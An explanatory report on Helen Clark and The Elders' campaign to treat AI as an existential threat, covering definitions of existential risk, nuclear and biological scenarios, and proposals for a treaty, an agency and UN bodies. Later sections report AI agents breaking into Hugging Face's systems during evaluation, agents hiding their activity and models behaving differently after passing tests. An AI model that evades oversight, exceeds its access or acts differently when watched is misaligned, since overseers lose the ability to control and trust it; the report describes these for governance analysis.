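# Helen Clark and The Elders on AI as an Existential Threat and How to Govern It

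## Who Helen Clark and The Elders are, and how AI joined their agenda

The Elders are a group of former presidents, prime ministers, UN officials and human rights figures whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007. Since 2023 they have called artificial intelligence an existential threat, meaning a danger to all humanity, if governments leave it without common rules. They place it beside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and want governments to agree on binding international rules for it. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, joined the group in September 2023, a few months after its first statement on AI. She has signed its main AI texts since then, though other members have done most of the talking about AI.

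### Clark's career

Clark taught political studies at the University of Auckland until she entered parliament in 1981, according to *Helen Clark*, The Elders' short biography of her. She served three terms as prime minister, from 1999 to 2008.

New Zealand's nuclear-free policy dates from the 1980s, when Clark was a Labour member of parliament and not yet prime minister. McLauchlan (2026) gives her account in *Off the guardrails*, a New Zealand Listener profile of 22 August 2026 that Clark's husband has reposted. Before the 1984 election, she recalled, it was "almost a sacred cow" that no party could do anything to hurt ANZUS, the defence pact with Australia and the United States. Labour adopted the policy anyway, at first without intending to leave the pact, but the Americans and Australians would not accept it and the countries went separate ways. In time the nuclear-free policy became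 the new sacred cow, which no politician would speak against. Clark concluded that "it often comes down to leadership, really."

She was talking there about domestic problems that New Zealand politicians avoid, and she did not apply the lesson to AI, but The Elders reason about AI in much the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which outlines their current programme, The Elders attribute the lack of governance to a failure of political leadership and international cooperation, and deny that it is a technical problem. Clark also has some experience of regulating a powerful technology company. In 2006 her government began to break up Telecom, then a monopoly, after she saw at a summit in South Korea how far New Zealand's communications lagged.

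From 2009 to 2017 she was Administrator of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the first woman in the post. She told McLauchlan that the job differed from being prime minister because UNDP advises, whereas a prime minister's cabinet could draw up a plan and be reasonably confident of carrying it out. With The Elders she has even less power to carry out plans, since UNDP at least runs programmes in the countries it advises.

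Clark came to The Elders through her work in public health. In July 2020 the head of the World Health Organization appointed her to lead the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response with Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia who was already an Elder. The panel reviewed how the world had handled Covid-19 and reported in May 2021. When Clark joined The Elders two years later, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland who then chaired the group, singled out her leadership on pandemics as something the members would value.

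She still works mostly on health. As of August 2026 she chaired Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, an appointment she announced on her website in October 2025. She also chaired two partnerships linked to the World Health Organization, one on health systems research and one on the health of mothers and children. Outside health, McLauchlan lists her as chair of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which promotes open accounting for oil, gas and mining revenue, the Global Commission on Drug Policy, and the Global Leadership Foundation, through which former leaders give current ones confidential advice. She has been one of the presidents of Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, since July 2021, according to Helen Clark's *Other International Roles*. None of these bodies works mainly on AI.

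### How The Elders work

The Elders have no formal power to legislate, vote at the UN or bind a government, and they address bodies such as the Security Council by invitation. In law they are the unpaid trustees of a small English charity, The Elders Foundation. *Learning from History, Leading for the Future* (2026), their annual review for 2025, reports spending of £3.7 million and an average staff of 21. At the end of that year The Elders had eleven active members, chaired by Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Clark chairs the committee that scrutinises the charity's audit, finances and governance.

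The Elders talk privately with serving leaders and apply public pressure through statements, newspaper articles and speeches, often alongside other organisations. Clark told McLauchlan that the members meet twice a year as a board and occasionally hold a retreat. She said that some go on missions, such as the visit she and Robinson had just made to the West Bank, and that the group attends the UN General Assembly and the Munich Security Conference.

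McLauchlan asked Clark whether politicians tell her that she no longer has to face an election and has forgotten what politics is like. She replied that leaders know the Elders have been in their shoes, "so you do get a hearing, definitely", but added that some Elders have never led a country. According to the group's own records, its members met eleven heads of state or government in 2024, which supports her modest claim about access.

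Whether a hearing changes anything is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from The Elders themselves. Their 2024 review, *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats*, describes one of the more traceable cases. In May 2024 the members met Brazil's finance minister, Fernando Haddad, and encouraged him to have a climate scientist address the G20 finance ministers that July. He did, which is a real result, though far short of a treaty. Alistair Fernie, the group's chief executive, was fairly candid about the model's limits in the 2025 review. He wrote that people often told him it "doesn't work when leaders don't respect wisdom and moral authority", while others told him that the group's moral voice had never been more necessary. He saw truth in both views.

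### How AI joined the agenda

In 2022 the board approved a strategy for 2023 to 2027 that covered the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the group's older work on conflict, but not AI. In their first statement on AI, which Robinson later dated to May 2023, The Elders asked for a treaty to create an international AI safety agency. Clark had no part in this, since she became a trustee only on 14 September 2023, according to the charity-register entry for *The Elders Foundation*.

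When The Elders announced Helen Clark's membership, they mentioned "existential threats such as the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons" but not AI. Clark's statement referred to existential threats in general. The omission doesn't mean much, because the three examples are the three programmes of the strategy and "such as" leaves room for others. But it does suggest that The Elders did not recruit her for her views on AI.

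AI returned to The Elders' agenda in 2024 as part of a one-year project on what the group calls long-view leadership, which means thinking past the next election, following evidence and relying on international cooperation. The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (2024) opened the project on 15 February with a letter to world leaders about existential threats, including AI. Clark signed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and it eventually drew nearly 4,000 signatures.

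The project culminated in September with an event in New York, on the eve of the UN's Summit of the Future. Clark and Santos spoke there about the links between pandemics and the climate and nature crisis. Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, covered AI in his keynote, and a separate panel discussed its governance. At the end, the members and a group of young experts presented *Intergenerational call to action*, a joint appeal to decision-makers by Robinson, Ban and colleagues. A month later, The Elders (2024) urged governments to carry out the AI provisions of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN member states had adopted at the summit. All twelve Elders active at the time, including Clark, signed the statement.

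Then the project ended, and in 2025 AI had no budget line of its own. The group moved some of the work into its four standing programmes, and Clark's contribution that year was part of the pandemics programme. At the Munich Security Conference she worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, on leadership in biosecurity. She also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a warning about the use of AI to create biological dangers such as an engineered pathogen, and gave a keynote speech to a working group of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Biosecurity is the only AI issue on which Clark has been the group's leading figure, and it follows directly from her earlier work.

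During a mid-term review of their strategy, The Elders decided to treat AI as a separate subject. In July 2025 Clark, Santos, Graça Machel and Ernesto Zedillo met advisers and outside experts in Morocco to discuss whether the strategy still suited world conditions. The full board met in October and added AI as a fifth programme, which Fernie called the biggest decision of the review. The board left setting the programme's objectives to its first meeting of 2026.

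Clark told McLauchlan that she had also attended a retreat on AI outside London in 2026. She said the group was taking up the subject because global governance was lacking and national governance was "not particularly effective" either. On 27 March 2026, The Elders published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a call signed by five Elders and eleven outside figures. They filed the document as an "AI convening declaration", so it may well have come out of that retreat, though it contains no mention of a meeting.

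| Date | Text | Elders who signed | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement proposing an international AI safety agency | Eleven | Not yet a member |
| 15 February 2024 | Open letter on long-view leadership | Eleven, plus two emeritus members | Signed |
| Mid-2024 | Statement on slow progress in AI governance | Robinson alone | Did not sign |
| September 2024 | Intergenerational call to action | All twelve | Signed |
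| 21 October 2024 | Statement after the Summit of the Future | All twelve | Signed |
| 2025 | NTI statement on AI and biological risk | Not a text of the group | Signed as a member of The Elders |
| 27 March 2026 | Call to governments to manage AI | Five | Signed |
| July 2026 | Nobel laureates' declaration on AI and nuclear weapons | Santos and Denis Mukwege | No recorded part |

Robinson and Santos have been the group's main voices on AI. Robinson was the only Elder quoted in the 2023 statement. In March 2024 she and Tegmark wrote an article for Le Monde about the open letter. That summer The Elders published a statement in her name alone, in which she complained that AI companies were making the big decisions with few checks on them. Santos's name heads the March 2026 call. In July 2026 he and Mukwege, the Congolese surgeon and fellow laureate, went to the Vatican to sign the declaration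 reproduced in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

Some of this prominence comes with the role of chair, which Robinson held until the end of October 2024 and Santos has held since. But Robinson has stayed prominent since leaving the role, and she hosts three of the six episodes of *ProHuman*, a podcast series that accompanied the launch of The Elders' AI programme. Santos, Clark and Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN human rights chief, host one each. In her episode, Clark talks to Sam Ramadori, chief executive of the AI organisation LawZero, about how governments can cooperate to build trustworthy AI. Clark is a contributor to the group's work on AI in general, and it would be wrong to credit her with the group's positions or to treat every sentence she has signed as her own.

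### Partners and money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI, is The Elders' closest partner on AI. It issued the 2024 letter jointly with The Elders and collaborates with them and the magazine Foreign Policy on the podcast. Future of Life Institute's *The Elders* (2025) also records a grant of $294,160 from the institute for the long-view leadership project, which covered all four threats, not only AI. The Packard Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave $150,000 in 2023 for a campaign and symposium on existential threats, according to Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation*. The Elders spent about £1.1 million on the project in 2024. The two grants together would have covered only about a third of that, even if all the money had gone into that year.

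The Elders thank a different donor, the American philanthropy the Patrick J McGovern Foundation, for supporting their newer programme on AI. The acknowledgement appears beneath the March 2026 call and doesn't give a sum. The 2025 accounts contain no grant reserved for AI, so this support probably dates from 2026.

The Elders had asked for a treaty and an international agency more than eight months before they and the institute published their letter. This timing is evidence against the idea that the institute shaped the group's most ambitious demand. The institute could still plausibly have influenced the campaign's other demands, because it pays for the campaign, helped write its central letter and has strong views of its own.

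## What The Elders mean by calling AI an existential threat

In their 2023 statement, The Elders wrote that, without proper global regulation, the pace of AI progress "poses an existential threat to humanity". They didn't define the term. They came closest in a February 2024 joint letter with the Future of Life Institute. *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* described the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI as threats that "put all humanity at risk".

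Academic writers usually mean something narrower by the term. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) counts a risk as existential only if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, would be horrific but in his terms "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could happen through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia, according to a review of his 2020 book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

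The Elders call a danger existential if it threatens everyone alive, while Bostrom and Ord also require that humanity could never recover from it. Bostrom also gave a looser definition, a risk in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which is close to The Elders' phrase.

### Three cases

In 2023, The Elders warned that "uncontrolled AI" could make an accidental nuclear launch and a bio-engineered pandemic more likely. They also warned of malicious use by terrorists and governments, and of threats to human rights, equal treatment and democracy. The threats to democracy include mass political disinformation.

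An accidental launch might well begin with a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack that was not happening, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, disregarded it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report funded by the Future of Life Institute, AI could make such an episode more dangerous. Analysts can't easily trace how an opaque model arrived at its warning, and people under time pressure tend to defer to the machine. Faster systems on both sides also leave less time to check a warning.

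Even if the mistake led to a full nuclear exchange, it would probably fail the strict test. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes how his team imagined AI launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They concluded that some people would most likely survive, because there are too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team considered only extinction, not the collapse of civilisation, so a full exchange could still count as Ord's unrecoverable collapse, although Vermeer thinks the survivors might be able to rebuild. A single missile, with no escalation, would cause neither extinction nor a collapse of that kind.

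An engineered pandemic can meet the strict definition, but only in an extreme form. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team nonetheless judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100 percent, and that AI could help spread them fast enough to reach the whole world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The Federation of American Scientists points to earlier obstacles, including laboratory skill, unwritten know-how and access to materials, none of which a model can simply supply. A lesser engineered outbreak, even one that killed millions, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Vermeer also concluded that no extinction scenario could happen by accident,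 so a pandemic would have to be a deliberate attack to qualify.

Disinformation does not meet the definition by itself, since a country can recover from a stolen election or even a period of dictatorship. The best argument for counting it comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writers, including Ord, picture a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms could instead accumulate and worsen one another until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, synthetic propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, while hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment weaken society in other ways. This thought experiment can show that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is. Disinformation is also only one of several causes in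 it, and would rarely cause such a collapse alone.

The Elders seem to see the cases in much the same way. In 2023 they put the threats to democracy in a separate sentence from the catastrophes. The outline of their current programme lists misinformation, unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, but uses the word "existential" only for "AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons".

The Elders also use the term loosely for threats other than AI, so it would be unfair to criticize only their claims about AI for it. Vermeer's team also found that ordinary climate change, even if AI sped it up, would not wipe out humanity. So if an existential threat must be able to cause extinction, nuclear war and climate change, two other threats on The Elders' list, may not qualify either. Their case for government action does not depend on this strict definition. A pandemic that killed a tenth of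 humanity would be reason enough to want international rules, whether or not the rest recovered.

### The argument and its weak points

The Elders have never set out their reasoning step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is advancing very fast.
2. Without global rules, it could cause a catastrophe.
3. No country can manage the danger alone.
4. So leaders must build joint governance.

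Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* presents the sceptical view that AI firms are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity. Events have weakened this objection. The Federation of American Scientists records that by May 2026 the leading models could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help people plan multi-step experiments. Researchers had also begun to measure how far AI was automating AI research. The Elders' argument doesn't depend on a machine with general intelligence, because a warning system that people trust too much, or a model that helps with pathogen design, would be enough to pose the threat they describe.

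It is harder to judge whether the result would be a catastrophe. RAND researchers who examined how AI could cause a major war concluded that it probably wouldn't. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages attack, and institutions and human oversight add further protection. This is a good objection to the nuclear case, and history mostly supports it. But AI could weaken some of those protections, especially by giving leaders less time to think. Deterrence also does little to stop a small group that wants to start a pandemic, which is the case with the highest stakes.

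The Elders overstate the claim that no country can cope alone. Another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), suggests that decision-makers concentrate on the more promising legal tools that don't require the US federal government. If useful steps are possible below the national level, a country that hosts leading AI companies can surely do a good deal by itself. It still seems right that national action isn't enough, because a pathogen released under lax rules in one country will reach the others, and strict rules at home do nothing about a rival's warning system. But this is a reason to act jointly as well as nationally, and it gives no government a reason to wait for the rest.

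Even leaders who accept all this may not cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists warns that if they believe a rival could gain a permanent lead in AI, they will feel pressure to deploy faster and relax safety limits. The Elders and their allies respond by citing precedents for cooperation. In The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute points to the ban on biological weapons and the recovery of the ozone layer. Both show that rivals can agree on a common danger, but they were easier cases because governments expect far more military and economic benefit from AI than they did from germ weapons or ozone-depleting chemicals. The nuclear treaty that The Elders took as a model in 2023 is a closer precedent because it covers a weapon that states badly wanted.

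Vermeer's recommendations also raise doubt about whether AI is the right place to intervene. He would reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse chemicals and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whatever the cause of a disaster. The Elders can accept all of these measures, and their 2024 letter contains similar requests. Vermeer also supports investment in AI safety research, so he and The Elders disagree less than it might seem.

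### Misuse, and one mention of losing control

Nearly all of these dangers involve people misusing AI or AI making an existing danger worse. Many AI researchers also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely hard or impossible. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes a sudden version, in which AI automates AI research and advances faster than people can oversee it, from a gradual one, in which people keep handing over decisions to systems they understand less and less.

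The Elders have written very little about loss of control or human extinction. The phrase "uncontrolled AI" in their 2023 statement more likely means AI without regulation than AI that escapes human control, because they used it again when arguing that the industry must not regulate itself. They noted with alarm that heads of AI companies admit nobody fully understands their systems. They also cited a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, whose signatories had called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". The Elders paraphrased it as a warning about a "societal-scale risk" and dropped the word "extinction", which suggests that human extinction was not their main concern.

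The clearest passage on control is in the July 2026 declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which The Elders reproduced. Its signatories said that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor and halt the systems. They meant a process in which AI improves AI with no people involved, and the improved version then does the same. There is no record that Clark took part in the declaration, so it is not evidence of her views.

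### The letter of February 2024

The open letter, which Clark signed, is much more cautious about AI than the 2023 statement. "We are at a precipice," the signatories wrote, and some of the threats "jeopardise the very existence of life on earth". In the next sentence they admitted that they did not yet know how significant the emerging risks of AI would be. They cited climate change, Covid-19 and open talk of using nuclear weapons as examples of harm already under way, but gave no such example for AI.

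Most of the letter is about leadership. The signatories complained that too many leaders lack the will or the ability to act and look for short-term fixes, and they set out five principles of long-view leadership. Leaders should have the courage to:

- think beyond short political cycles, for the sake of present and future generations
- accept compromise and collaboration for the good of the whole world
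- show compassion for all people, with sustainable policies that respect equal dignity and rights
- uphold international law, and accept the transparency and accountability that lasting agreements need
- commit to a hopeful shared future and not play to past divisions.

These principles are a weak guide to AI because few politicians would say they disagreed with any of them. The one about international law is the most specific, since a government can visibly break it. The others describe a good leader but don't settle what that leader should do about, for example, a company that wants to release a dangerous model.

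The letter makes four policy requests, and the one on AI is the weakest. The signatories asked governments to agree how to finance the move to clean energy. They also wanted nuclear arms control talks to restart and an equitable treaty on pandemics. Anyone could check later whether the talks had resumed or the treaty existed. On AI, they asked governments only to "start to build the global governance needed" to make it a force for good and "not a runaway risk", which a single conference could satisfy.

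There was a decent reason for the difference. Diplomats were already negotiating a pandemic treaty, and arms control had decades of agreements behind it, whereas AI had no comparable process to restart or complete. But The Elders had asked for a treaty and a new agency only the year before, and the letter mentioned neither. The breadth of the coalition may explain the omission. The Elders (2024) listed Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark as signatories, along with the musicians Annie Lennox and Peter Gabriel, the climate activists Luisa Neubauer and Vanessa Nakate, and several former heads of government. Mohamed ElBaradei also signed, and he used to run the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body on which The Elders had wanted to model an AI agency. Even so, a detailed plan for AI would have been a lot to ask of people who had mostly signed because of other causes.

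More than 130 public figures had signed at the launch, according to Duncan's report in the Emirati newspaper The National, *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*. The Elders later said that over 150 had signed, from nearly 60 countries. Members of the public could also sign. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 2,672 signatures at one point, and the total later reached nearly 4,000.

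Duncan presented the letter as a warning about all four threats, timed for the Munich Security Conference, and opened with Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister. The technology press emphasized AI. Silicon UK's headline, *Open Letter Urges Action To Address AI, And Other Global Risks*, named only AI and grouped climate change, pandemics and nuclear war as "other" risks. TechSpot also listed AI first. Someone who read only those reports would have thought AI was the letter's main subject, although the letter developed it the least of the four threats.

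*Nelson Mandela's organization, The Elders, backing x risk* is an online discussion among effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. One participant welcomed support from a different demographic and wondered whether the word "precipice" in the letter alluded to Ord's book. It may have, but the word is common, and the letter doesn't include Ord's definition.

### The call of March 2026

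The emphasis had shifted considerably by the March 2026 call to governments, which Clark also signed. In it, The Elders and their eleven co-signatories wrote about a gap in governance that was "becoming a crisis" and harms that were already visible, without using the words "existential" or "extinction".

The Elders called for urgent action in three areas. On peace and security, they said that armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely, that these systems were already enabling violations of international law, and that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". On the rule of law and human rights, they listed mass surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and a breakdown in trust. On the environment, they objected to data centres that use more electricity than entire countries and deplete water where it is scarce. Of these concerns, only the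 biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be existential in the strict sense.

The signatories also rejected three excuses for not regulating AI: that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They called all three misleading but didn't argue the point at length. Self-regulation is the easiest excuse to dismiss, because a company that takes costly precautions can lose business to one that doesn't. Speed is a real difficulty for anyone drafting detailed rules, though it is also a reason to start early. Competition is the hardest to dismiss, because a government may sincerely believe that its citizens will be less safe if a rival gets ahead, and telling it that public safety comes first won't change its mind.

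The most distinctive part of the call is probably its demand that "AI safety must be broadened" to cover social, political and economic impact. In the AI industry, "safety" often refers to preventing catastrophes and keeping models under control. The signatories wanted it to include AI's effects on jobs, elections and rights. They left environmental impact out of that sentence, although it was one of their three urgent areas. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy and one of the signatories, made a similar point in *Mandela's Legacy in Action* (Austin, 2026), saying that present choices would shape "who benefits from AI and who bears its risks".

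### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The broader idea of safety is also an answer to people who think that warnings about extinction do damage. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes the case more bluntly and cites wrongful arrests and housing discrimination as examples of what the "hype" obscures. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for directing political energy toward speculative future systems, and cites the British AI Security Institute's focus on extreme risks as one example.

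This is probably wrong as a claim about public opinion. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as discrimination, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about bias and job losses. The experiments can't show how ministries set priorities, however, so they don't refute the complaint about governments. Officials have limited time and money, and an institute set up to study extreme risks may well leave less of both for housing discrimination.

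There is also a practical argument for talking about nearby harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They write that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when the subject is work, relationships or mental health. Because The Elders rely on public pressure, this favours their March 2026 approach over their 2024 one.

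The list of signatories supports the same point. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who have both warned about advanced AI beyond human control, signed beside Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who study the harm that AI does to people now. The two camps have often treated each other as rivals. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms gives them a theoretical reason to cooperate, because in her view surveillance and disinformation can be early stages of a catastrophe. The signatories listed harms from both traditions and asked governments to deal with them all, but offered no such theory.

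That makes it a weak guide to what governments should do first. The signatories did not rank the three areas, and the remedies have little in common. Defence ministries and the laws of war deal with limits on AI in weapons, courts and equality bodies deal with discrimination, and planning authorities deal with water use. A government could tighten the rules for data centres, do nothing about biological weapons and still claim to have responded.

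In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) questioned how people had come to treat AI as a single thing, whatever else they disagreed about. The call she signed three years later treats it that way, using one term for targeting software, surveillance systems and data centres. The call doesn't mention loss of control, the danger most closely associated with Bengio and Russell, which may have been left out so that everyone would sign.

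## The international agency, the treaty and the role of the UN

The Elders made their first and most specific proposal for who should govern AI in May 2023, before Clark joined. They called for an international AI safety agency, to be created by treaty. A country or group of countries would make a request through the UN General Assembly, and the International Law Commission would then draft the treaty. The statement omits the next stage, in which governments would negotiate the text, sign it and ratify it.

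The Elders argued that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise to govern AI. They wanted the new arrangements to keep AI within international law and human rights treaties, and to share its benefits with poorer countries. They didn't specify what the agency could inspect, who would belong to it or what would happen to a government that ignored it.

### The route through the International Law Commission

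The Commission consists of 34 lawyers whom the General Assembly elects for five-year terms. They serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments. For each topic they usually appoint a special rapporteur, who studies the existing law and proposes articles. The members debate these over several yearly sessions, adopt a first version, give governments time to comment and then revise it. The Commission can't make law. Its final draft goes to the Assembly, whose members may turn it into a treaty, call a conference or take no action.

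Drafting often takes five to ten years, but the Commission worked for more than four decades on its articles about when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The International Criminal Court is a closer precedent, because it too was a new institution. The Assembly asked the Commission to consider such a court in 1989, and the Commission delivered a draft statute in 1994. Governments adopted their own version in 1998, and the court was established in 2002. On that timetable, a request made in 2023 would produce an AI agency in about 2036.

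The Commission can move faster when governments want it to. In December 1971 the Assembly asked for a draft treaty on crimes against diplomats. The Commission finished it the next year, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 1973. But that treaty deals with a narrow set of crimes and creates no institution.

The major powers were involved from the start in the nuclear agency and treaty that The Elders took as their model. A small group of governments negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after President Eisenhower proposed such a body in 1953. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape when the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before a disarmament committee in 1967. The Elders' route has the advantage that any state can begin it and no state has a veto in the General Assembly, but a group of lawyers could spend years on a text that the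 major powers had never wanted.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors compare a state's declared stocks of uranium and plutonium with what they measure on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a possible bomb. If a state breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

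Computing hardware is the closest thing AI has to plutonium, because companies train the largest models on huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few firms can make, in buildings that are hard to hide. An inspector could count the chips, check a data centre's records and flag any training run above an agreed size. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a threshold to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. But training methods improve, so a model below the threshold may soon match an older one above it. A finished model is also a file that someone can copy to another country. And the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, so an inspector who counts them learns little about the danger.

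Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the nuclear comparison in a June 2023 Chatham House commentary, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI, and that outsiders can verify and audit those constraints. Such inspectors would examine a company's conduct, such as its test results, security and release decisions, more than a stock of material. This seems more workable than counting chips alone, and it makes an aviation or banking regulator a better model than the IAEA.

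AI inspectors would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors do not, because a model could pass a test and behave differently afterwards. The UN's new scientific panel on AI warned in September 2026 that AI agents are getting better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity.

Getting states to consent is an even bigger problem. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would place the lightest duties on the United States and China, where the leading companies are. It would have to do the reverse and start with the strongest states.

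The system for controlling nuclear weapons has had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal, and Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many feared in the 1960s. An AI agency could also be worth having despite gaps, though a copied model might spread much faster than a nuclear weapons programme.

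### What the UN chose in 2024

In a mid-2024 statement published by The Elders, Robinson, then the group's chair, repeated the call for an international AI safety body and wrote that her fellow Elders joined her in it. She objected to leaving safety to voluntary agreements between companies and a few governments. She hoped for "bold and ambitious recommendations" from the High-level Advisory Body, the expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed to study AI governance.

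The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that September. It recommended:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments and others
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build expertise in countries that lack it
- a global fund for AI
- a common framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

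The Advisory Body considered an international agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It left the option open, reasoning that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and concentrated.

A few days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which took up even less. In its section on AI, they committed to creating the scientific panel and starting the dialogue. They also asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding to help countries build AI capacity. The Compact does not provide for an agency or for negotiating a treaty on AI.

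In their response of 21 October 2024, The Elders, this time including Clark, called the proposals for the panel and the dialogue "timely". They praised the AI safety summits for bringing the United States and China together and welcomed a proposed network of national AI safety institutes. They wanted someone to harmonise these scattered efforts, and supported the Advisory Body's idea that the UN should play a "connecting role".

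The Elders did not repeat their call for a treaty or an agency. They still wanted "meaningful and enforceable regulation", but none of the bodies they welcomed could enforce anything. The change was probably tactical, because governments had just agreed to two new institutions and needed encouragement to build them. But it was still a retreat, and it came only months after Robinson had repeated the original demand.

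The Elders have since partly returned to their earlier position. They and their co-signatories gave the UN an "essential role" in the March 2026 call, which Clark signed, but did not specify a new body. The Elders ask governments, in the outline of their AI programme, to "work towards a global norm-setting body". Such a body would write standards, whereas an agency on the nuclear model would also check whether states followed them.

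### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

The General Assembly set up both bodies in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, and Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* dates the start of the dialogue to 25 September. The resolution limits them to non-military AI, which excludes AI in nuclear command, one of the dangers The Elders fear most.

The panel has 40 independent experts. They completed a preliminary report in three months and presented it in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complained that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and feared that governments would copy the omission into policy.

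The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single subject, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could reliably control such agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel has no power to give orders, but it assessed a new danger within months, which the treaty route could never have done.

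The dialogue has moved more slowly. Its first meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers for EJIL: Talk!, found a basic split in the participants' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about which forum should deal with risks to peace and security.

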